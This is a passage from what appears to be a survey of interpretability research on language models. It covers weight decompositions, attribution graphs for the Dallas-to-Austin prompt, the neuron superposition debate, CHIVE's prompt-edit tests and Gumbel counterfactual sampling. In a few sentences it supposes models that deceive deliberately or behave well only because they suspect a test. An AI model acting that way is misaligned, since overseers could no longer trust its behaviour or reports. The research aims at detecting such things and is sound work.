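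*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to simplicity, approximating a matrix as the product of two others in which many entries are zero. Each resulting rank-one component reads from and writes to relatively few positions. A few thousand tokens of text were enough to fit the components for one GPT-2 matrix, compared with about a million for the methods that train a replacement.

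The largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, in which they replaced a single matrix. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90 nats. Retraining only the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The sparse model needed more than 100 times as much text.

These units only approximate the original matrix, so an explanation based on them strictly applies only to the replacement. A close match between the weights also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Yan and colleagues allowed the two factors a quarter as many nonzero entries as one GPT-2 matrix. When they fitted the factors to the weights alone, the product differed from the original matrix by 37 percent. When they used sample activations in the fitting, it differed by 42 percent but preserved the model's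 predictions better, because the errors were in directions that the model's activations seldom take.

### More than one way to split a model

Many decompositions can add up to the same matrix. As a control, Yan and colleagues rebuilt a GPT-2 matrix exactly from randomly chosen directions, and they could have chosen infinitely many others. Requiring the components to be simple and sparsely used is supposed to narrow the options, but it doesn't seem to leave just one.

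The VPD team repeated its decomposition with different random seeds and compared each component with its closest match from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the lists of numbers that the components read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 for both before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* replies that there may be no single correct decomposition. Many different networks can solve the same problem equally well, and many sets of components could likewise describe one network faithfully. The paper treats faithfulness as more important than getting the same components every time.

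This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusions one can draw from a decomposition. Braun and colleagues had argued that components meeting their conditions should be called the network's mechanisms. If many different sets meet them, the figure of 205 components per token depends on the particular decomposition as well as the model. Cao and colleagues try to reduce the ambiguity by tying components to activations. But Braun and colleagues had turned to parameters partly because methods for splitting up activations don't find a unique set of units either, so ASPD may have the same problem.

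The components may also reflect the penalties used to find them. VPD, for example, gives a larger penalty to one component that matters on half of all tokens than to two components that each matter on a quarter. This is meant to separate unrelated functions that happen to fit into one rank-one component. The team doesn't claim that any of its penalties is the best choice, and says that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is.

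They defend VPD by arguing that it imposes less than rival methods do. Any combination of its components is a possible set of weights for the original model, whereas a transcoder is a different network that may produce the right output in a different way. As evidence, they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight and found that VPD used about the same number each time. Larger transcoders used more units and often split one broad concept into several narrow ones.

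The other result comes from transcoders trained to match the model's final output. Some raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when they received the original model's activations, as they had in training, but by about 3 nats when they received one another's output instead. VPD's components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in all the tests.

One critic worried that methods of this kind work only for functions that a model uses rarely, and that the most important functions, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active much of the time. A developer replied that VPD had found a pair of components that the model uses almost constantly to direct attention to recent tokens. The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several functions in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

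Even a perfect decomposition would need interpreting. A language model wrote the labels for VPD's components from examples of text, and some are wrong or incomplete. One of the six components behind "her" is active on women's names but also in scientific passages. The team does not fully understand the set of 150 components, which accounts for a single word in a very short sentence. They hope to automate much of the interpretation.

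The combined effect of components is also hard to work out, because it passes through the neurons' nonlinear functions. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a constant b of −1.5 and two components each add 1 to its input. With either component alone the neuron outputs 0, but with both it outputs 0.5, so the output can't be divided into fixed contributions from each. The VPD team's preliminary analysis suggests that such interactions are simpler than they might have been. Yan and colleagues measured interactions between their own units in GPT-2 and found that units feeding into the neurons interacted widely, while those carrying the neurons' output onward were mostly independent.

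## Finding the parts behind one answer

Most of the results so far, including the figure of 205 components per token, are averages over many texts, and an average can hide a large effect on a single answer. If deleting a part raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing else, it ruins that one prediction but raises the average loss by only 0.0005 nats. To explain a single answer, researchers trace it back through the activations that produced it.

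In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might instead have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, and the answer alone doesn't show which method it used.

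### Drawing the graph

The team assumed that Claude's neurons were too polysemantic to interpret directly, so they first trained a more readable substitute for its MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The substitute is a type of transcoder with 30 million learned units, called features, of which only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

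The substitute is imperfect. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing all the MLP blocks left the most likely next token unchanged on about half of the prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, which make up the difference between the substitute and the original. They also freeze the attention fractions and the normalisation step at their values from the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

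Freezing these steps makes the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, and the virtual weight from it to a "say Austin" feature is 0.3. "Texas" then adds 0.6 to the input of "say Austin". If all other contributions come to 0.7, the total input is 1.3, and a little under half of it comes from "Texas".

An attribution graph shows each such contribution as an arrow. The arrows connect the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with the least influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 percent of the explained behaviour, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers grouped similar features by hand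 and drew a much simpler diagram of the groups.

### Swapping Texas for California

In this diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the diagram contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

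Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They grouped and labeled the features before measuring any effects, then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

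They then ran Claude on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features, and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", California's capital. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so Claude must be able to use an intermediate representation of the state. Swaps involving places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

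These experiments are good evidence that the two-step route exists, but they don't show how much it and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer, "Austin". Setting a feature to a negative value is also a larger change than removing it. The researchers' method of intervening guaranteed some of the predicted changes in other features, so they relied mainly on Claude's final answers.

The team also traced a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. One route to "basketball" depended on features for Michael Jordan, and a more general "say a sport" route started from the word "sport". The general route presumably makes "baseball" more likely too, so it would explain why the model names a sport, but only the Jordan route can explain why that sport is basketball. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B could not answer these two questions separately.

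### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some gaps follow from how the method works. Nothing feeds into an error node, so tracing stops there. Because the attention fractions are frozen, a graph can show information moving from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and they suspect it affects the answer mainly by directing attention. Since each feature can write to any later layer, the replacement model might also take one step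 where the original takes several.

Other groups have rebuilt the method for open-weight models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, participants in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic released a library called Circuit Tracer, which supports Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, among others. The research group EleutherAI released a separate library. Goodfire's VPD builds graphs from components of the weights.

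In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a replacement model is necessary, and traced answers through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had often underrated neurons because they used the numbers that an MLP block writes to the residual stream instead of the neurons' activations. The residual stream can be rotated freely, so there is no reason to expect each of its positions to have a clear function. Using the neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

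One of their tasks was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They measured how much higher the model's logit was for the correct form of the verb than for the wrong one. When the researchers held all but about 200 neurons at their average activations, nearly all of this difference remained. When they instead held only those 200 at their averages, the difference almost disappeared. These circuits were about as small as those made from learned features and needed no error nodes.

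They also repeated the Dallas experiment. An automatic search found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same kinds of groups as Claude's features. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. Because this model is not Claude, the agreement makes it less likely that the two-step route is an artifact of the replacement model.

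### Do neurons have one job?

If neurons are this useful, the usual reason for avoiding them may be wrong. That reason combines an observation, polysemanticity, with one possible explanation for it, superposition. The blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing the two.

To see how superposition might work, suppose a network has two neurons for three concepts. It could represent concept A by the activations (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87), three points spaced evenly around a circle. To detect A, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in A's pair and adds the results. This gives 1 if A is present and −0.5 if B or C is, and ReLU turns the negative number into zero. The network can tell the three concepts apart if they never occur together. If A and B do occur together, the activations add up to (0.5,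 0.87), and the detectors for A and B each give only 0.5. Anyone who studied the first neuron alone would find it involved in all three concepts.

Small networks trained on artificial data do learn arrangements like this. If a language model's residual stream has fewer positions than there are concepts to store, the concepts must overlap there too. Turner and colleagues' model, for example, stores 4,096 tokens in lists of 256 numbers. The dispute of late 2026 was about whether the neurons of real models also work this way.

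Cammarata, who had helped popularise the idea of superposition, argued in October 2026 that its best-known examples were mistakes. In one, from the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, a representation of cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use, but no later neuron uses that combination. Another neuron in the model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found on both.

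Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from neurons that acquire related functions as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated. If the functions grew out of one another, researchers can study the neuron as it is, whereas if superposition had combined them arbitrarily, researchers would have to untangle the network first.

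In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Newer models and better tools may explain some of the difference, but the criteria also matter. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several depending on how strict the judge is. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the 90 percent figure as precise.

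Reactions were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Cammarata's and Hilton's figures don't necessarily conflict, because researchers could label 90 percent of a model's neurons and still understand very little of what the model does.

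In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A second model used each description to distinguish passages that strongly activate the neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the description.

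A harder test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. The guessed values repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100 percent is the most that such a test could repair. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions are informative, at least about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single function or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

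Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once supports the same conclusion. These findings don't rule out superposition, because a concept could be spread over many neurons even if each of those neurons also had an understandable function of its own.

### How many neurons an answer needs

Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons the model needs for each token. In every layer, the router selects experts with a total of 4,096 neurons. They kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

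This count leaves out an extra expert that the model uses on every token and that the researchers left intact. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept was about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of treating the extra expert separately, lowered this share to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

In the same study, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed to stay within that 2.9 percent limit. In each of the four families of dense models (here, models without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

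| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers depend on the rule for choosing neurons. A strong activation isn't always an important one, as VPD's component for "to be" showed, so a better rule might need fewer neurons. Larger models also have lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise is fewer nats for them. This made the limit stricter for larger models and may explain part of the increase.

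Mixture-of-experts models can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. An expert's neurons activate most strongly on only a few kinds of token, but the router has already sorted the tokens that reach the expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The Goodfire model may be different because its router depends less on the token's identity, but nobody has yet run this check on it.

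Neither set of results refutes the other. Goodfire mainly claims that individual neurons have describable functions, while inneratom-ai's replies are about how many neurons work at once. Testing the 90 percent estimate directly would require labelling neurons independently, which inneratom-ai planned to do next.

### When every part is readable

Suppose Cammarata is right and every neuron has an accurate one-line description. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Someone who spent a minute on each would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. They would then know what each neuron responds to, but not yet how the neurons combined to produce the answer.

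The connections between neurons are even more numerous. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Most of these connections probably have a simple interpretation on their own, but there are too many for anyone to keep in mind.

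Explaining an answer shouldn't require all of this, because many of the neurons do the same thing whatever the answer is. Lindsey and colleagues found that a large share of the features in their graphs had obvious roles. On sums, for example, many features indicated only that the prompt was about numbers, which doesn't explain how the model chose one number over another. A researcher who asks why Claude answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento" can leave out everything that would have been the same for both answers.

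When Arora and colleagues went from 257 neurons to 23, they chose the ones whose descriptions made sense to them, but the other 234 had also passed the test for influence on the answer. The more a researcher selects by meaning, the more likely the remaining parts are to fit an explanation the researcher already expected. The experiments on the 23 neurons show that those neurons matter, but not that the rest can be ignored. VPD's six components for "her" also made a neat explanation until the researchers restored some of what they had left out.

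Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they hope to group and describe neurons automatically. Lindsey and colleagues had similarly written of their own graphs that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that Goodfire's results depend on the texts used to obtain them. People want to explain models partly because models sometimes do unexpected things in unusual situations, so the post proposes testing neurons on nonsense, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description based on ordinary text could miss a rare but important function, and removing that function would barely change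 the average loss.

The same post suggests judging explanations by whether they help someone predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A study from August 2026 had already applied this standard to three other interpretability tools.

### Testing explanations by editing prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The system looks for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and tries to find the cause by changing the prompt.

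In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first input, and then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returned numbers from 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't affect how the program runs, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Other names that suggested a range also caused the mistake and other neutral names prevented it, so Gemma was apparently relying on the names more than on the arithmetic.

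CHIVE produces such explanations in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time.
3. Opus then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time, and has a separate model count how often the behaviour occurs.
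4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

An investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues found that the resulting explanations were often compelling but probably partly wrong, so they tested interpretability tools using only the measured effects of the edits.

For the test, they showed a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and they left out cases in between. The edits that had no effect had seemed promising enough to try, so the model couldn't rule them out as obviously irrelevant.

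The model doing the predicting could also use one of three tools to examine Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. The table gives the results on 1,294 proposed edits. A score of 0.814 means that, given one edit that mattered and one that didn't, the model rated the first as more likely to matter 81.4 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

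| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the models, and two made Gemini much worse. Giving Opus more chances to use the tools made no difference. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either.

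The tools did change the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on those that did.

In one case, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that setting stopped Gemma from looking it up. Opus correctly traced the name to the setting when it had only the conversation. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and when Opus also had the autoencoder's descriptions, which often mentioned famous streamers, it wrongly predicted that changing the setting would have no effect.

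Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools failed because they usually describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

This is a strong result against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but the researchers didn't test attribution graphs or Goodfire's neuron descriptions. Attribution graphs might do better because they represent connections between parts. The researchers also let the predictors read activations but not patch them, because patching would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The tools had been useful in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to hide something and the hidden concept stood out in its activations.

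The test also covers only behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no edit can establish the cause, such as when a model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones.

They also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour. Training made it about as good as Opus, but a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well. The result is therefore no evidence that a model can use information about its own workings when it explains its behaviour.

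### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Anyone who uses ChatGPT can run small experiments like CHIVE's without access to the parameters. They can change one thing in the prompt and compare several responses to each version, since a single response may differ by chance. The result can be useful immediately. For example, a programmer who knows about Gemma's mistake can rename the inputs before asking for an explanation.

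Editing a prompt raises some of the same problems as editing a parameter. The effect depends on the replacement, and changing the wording can alter more than the experimenter intended. Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their claims because the edit had changed several things at once, and roughly another tenth because the effect didn't recur when a different agent made the same edit.

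Prompt edits also can't show how a model reached its answer. If a user replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", Claude's answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The change shows that the answer depends on the city, but it would happen whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised a capital for each city. To distinguish these two possibilities, Lindsey and colleagues left "Dallas" in the prompt and changed the representation of Texas inside the model.

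That change affected only one run. To correct Gemma's mistake for every user, a developer would have to change the parameters, and the prompt experiment doesn't show which ones. The developer could train the model on examples with misleading names, without knowing which neurons were responsible, and then use prompt edits to check whether the mistake was gone. But the model would use the new parameters for every other prompt too, so the developer would also have to check whether answers unrelated to randomNum had changed.

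## What the model would have said with different weights

Developers usually check a change to a model's weights by running the model again. This shows the changed model's answer now, but not the answer it would have given earlier, because the earlier answer depended partly on chance. If a model answers "yes", someone changes a weight, and the model then answers "no", the unchanged model might also have answered "no" on the second run.

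Running the model many times with the original and changed weights might show that the change raises the share of "no" answers from 27 to 38 percent. But we still wouldn't know whether a particular "yes" from the original model would have been a "no" with the changed weights.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the knowledge needed to answer them. The middle column of the table gives examples from his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*.

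| Level | Pearl's example | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | How often do prompts about Michael Jordan get the answer "basketball"? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | If we delete this weight, how often will the model say "no"? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The model said "yes" this morning. Would it have said "no" without this weight? |

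Observation is enough to answer questions about association, and experiments can answer questions about intervention. Counterfactual questions are harder because they concern a case that has already happened. As Pearl points out in his note, researchers can't go back to the people who took a drug and see how they would have done without it.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which even perfect experiments cannot answer a counterfactual question. Two worlds have the same disease and the same treatment. In the first, the treatment does nothing, and half of the patients survive whether they take it or not. In the second, half of the patients survive only if they take the treatment, and the other half only if they don't. A clinical trial gives the same result in both worlds, because half of the treated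 patients and half of the untreated ones survive.

Suppose a patient took the treatment and died. Without it, this patient would have died anyway in the world where the treatment does nothing, but would certainly have survived in the other world. Every experiment would have the same results in both worlds, so experiments can't show whether the patient would have survived without the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this limitation is normal. If someone picked a causal model at random, the probability that experiments would settle all its counterfactuals would be zero.

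### Two samplers with the same probabilities

The same problem arises when a language model picks a token. The parameters and the prompt fix the probability of each token, but there are many ways to draw a token from those probabilities.

One way to pick a word at random is to lay the candidates end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and then pick a random point on the line. Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the order of the candidates then affects the counterfactual. In their example, four outcomes, here called A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent. An intervention changes these to 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent.

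Suppose the original draw gave B. If the order is A, B, C, D, the random point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, A takes up no space, B covers 0 to 0.25, and C covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the same point now gives C. But if the order is A, B, D, C, the same point gives D. Nobody could tell these two samplers apart by running the model, however often, because both produce every word with the right frequency.

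The switch from B to C is also hard to believe, because the intervention made C less likely and left the probability of B unchanged. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a requirement called counterfactual stability, under which another outcome can replace the original only if the intervention raised its probability by a larger factor than it raised the original's. In this example, only D qualifies. They acknowledge that no data can test an assumption of this kind.

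### Adding noise to the logits

One sampler that satisfies the requirement uses the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians also use to model extreme values. To draw a number from it, take a random u between 0 and 1 and calculate

g = −ln(−ln u).

A u of 0.1 gives a g of −0.83, 0.5 gives 0.37, and 0.9 gives 2.25. The sampler draws a separate g for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the largest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability that the usual formula gives it.

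Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use this sampler in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* to ask what a model would have written with different parameters. The noise contains all the randomness, and the parameters and prompt determine everything else. The researchers can therefore change the parameters, keep the same noise, and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose the only candidates are "yes", with a logit of 1, and "no", with a logit of 0. A change to a weight lowers the logit of "yes" to 0.5. The original model says "yes" whenever 1 + g_yes is larger than g_no, which means that the difference g_no − g_yes is below 1. The changed model says "yes" whenever the same difference is below 0.5. The probability that the difference falls below any number x is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the probabilities of "yes" are

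before the change: 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.731

after the change: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.622.

The answer switches from "yes" to "no" only when the difference lies between 0.5 and 1, which has a probability of 0.731 − 0.622 = 0.109. Given that the model did say "yes", the probability that it would have said "no" is

0.109 / 0.731 ≈ 0.149,

or about 15 percent. If we instead ran the changed model with fresh noise, it would say "no" with a probability of 1 − 0.622, or about 38 percent. The table shows what happens over 1,000 occasions.

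| Original answer | Occasions | "No" after the change, same noise | "No" after the change, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 731 | 109 | 276 |
| No | 269 | 269 | 102 |
| Total | 1,000 | 378 | 378 |

Both methods give the same overall behavior for the changed model, with 378 "no" answers in total, but they differ in which of the original answers would have changed.

The table also shows how much the 15 percent depends on assumptions. The changed model answers "no" 378 times, and the original also answered "no" in at most 269 of those cases, so between 109 and 378 of them replace a "yes". Depending on the sampler, the counterfactual probability could be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. With only two possible answers, it is 15 percent if a change that makes "yes" less likely never turns a "no" into a "yes", whether or not the sampler uses Gumbel noise. Pearl calls this assumption monotonicity.

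When there is a whole vocabulary to choose from, monotonicity and stability aren't enough to determine a single counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise using Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which every option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, Gumbel noise is the only kind that reproduces a language model's usual probabilities under Thurstone's model. But a sampler doesn't have to follow that model, and Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other stable samplers exist and may give different counterfactuals.

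### Working backwards from a text

Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. In the yes/no example, they know that "yes" had the larger total. They first draw its total from a Gumbel distribution shifted up by ln(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31. If that total is 2.0, the noise for "yes" was 1.0, because its logit was 1. They then draw a total for "no", allowing only values below 2.0.

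If the total for "no" is 1.7, its noise was also 1.7, because its logit was 0. In the changed model, the total for "yes" is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so "no" wins. If the total for "no" is 0.4, "yes" still wins. So the answer changes only if "yes" originally won by less than 0.5.

For a longer text, the researchers infer the noise at every token and then have the changed model generate text with that noise. Once it picks a different token, its later logits depend on the new wording. If it writes past the end of the original, the researchers sample new noise for the extra tokens. The original text only narrows down what the noise could have been, so repeating the procedure can produce several different counterfactual texts.

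Recording the randomness while the model generates text avoids the inference. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes far less memory than saving the noise for the whole vocabulary. They change words instead of weights. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the noise, the next sentence keeps its form but mentions lavender. Reusing only the original random seed isn't enough, because the program restarts from an input with a different number of tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a similar replay to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

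### How far unrelated text changed

Shared noise helps measure the side effects of an edit. An unchanged model run twice with fresh noise will usually write two different continuations, so a difference between an original and an edited model could be due to chance. With shared noise, an unchanged model reproduces its text exactly, so any difference comes from the edit.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested three kinds of change:

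- They used MEMIT, a successor to the ROME method of editing facts, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT-2 XL, and the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand in another. They couldn't get such edits to work in Llama 3 8B.
- They steered both models, which means altering the activations in every run. One form of steering made activations for biographies of men resemble those for biographies of women. Another, used only in Llama, was meant to make the model more truthful.
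- They compared Llama 3 8B with the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

For each comparison, the original model was given the first five words of each of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and continued them by up to 25 tokens. The sentences were unrelated to the Louvre, koalas or gender, so a precise change should have left most of the continuations unchanged. The researchers measured edit distance, roughly the share of one text that must be altered to turn it into the other.

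The MEMIT edits were the most precise, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues plot larger distances for steering and instruction tuning without giving the figures, but their printed examples suggest the size of the gap. For a random sample of five prompts, each MEMIT-edited model reproduced four of the original continuations word for word, while the three steered models and the instruction-tuned one changed all five. One of the two continuations changed by the MEMIT edits was about a species of moth, which the original model described as native to Mexico and Central America. After the koala edit, the model described it as native to Switzerland and Italy, so the edit may have affected what the model writes about habitats in general.

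Edit distance probably exaggerates how much the models themselves changed, because one different token changes the input to every later step and the texts diverge from there. Some of the differences are also between two false statements. Richard Joseph Grosh was an academic, but when given his name, the original Llama described him as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the instruction-tuned version described him as a politician. The steering result for truthfulness needs particular caution because the steered model seems to have been built on the instruction-tuned Llama, so the comparison may combine the effects of instruction tuning and steering.

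In another test, the researchers took 75 texts in which GPT-2 XL had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and used the same noise to generate what the edited model would have written. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6 percent of the counterfactual texts and still in Paris in 45.4 percent. The second figure doesn't show how often the edited model normally says "Paris", because the researchers had selected texts in which the noise led to "Paris", and reusing that noise makes "Paris" more likely again, just as it made "yes" more likely in the earlier example. Three of the 13 prompts also contained the word "Paris" already.

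Where the location did change, other details often changed with it. In one text, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count this as evidence that the edit wasn't minimal, because of either side effects or the model's associations with Rome. But a pope is a reasonable founder for a museum in Rome, so the unedited model might also have generated one if the preceding text had contained "Rome". Chatzi and colleagues' method could test this by changing only "Paris" to "Rome" in the original model's text and keeping the noise the same.

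### A model with no hidden noise

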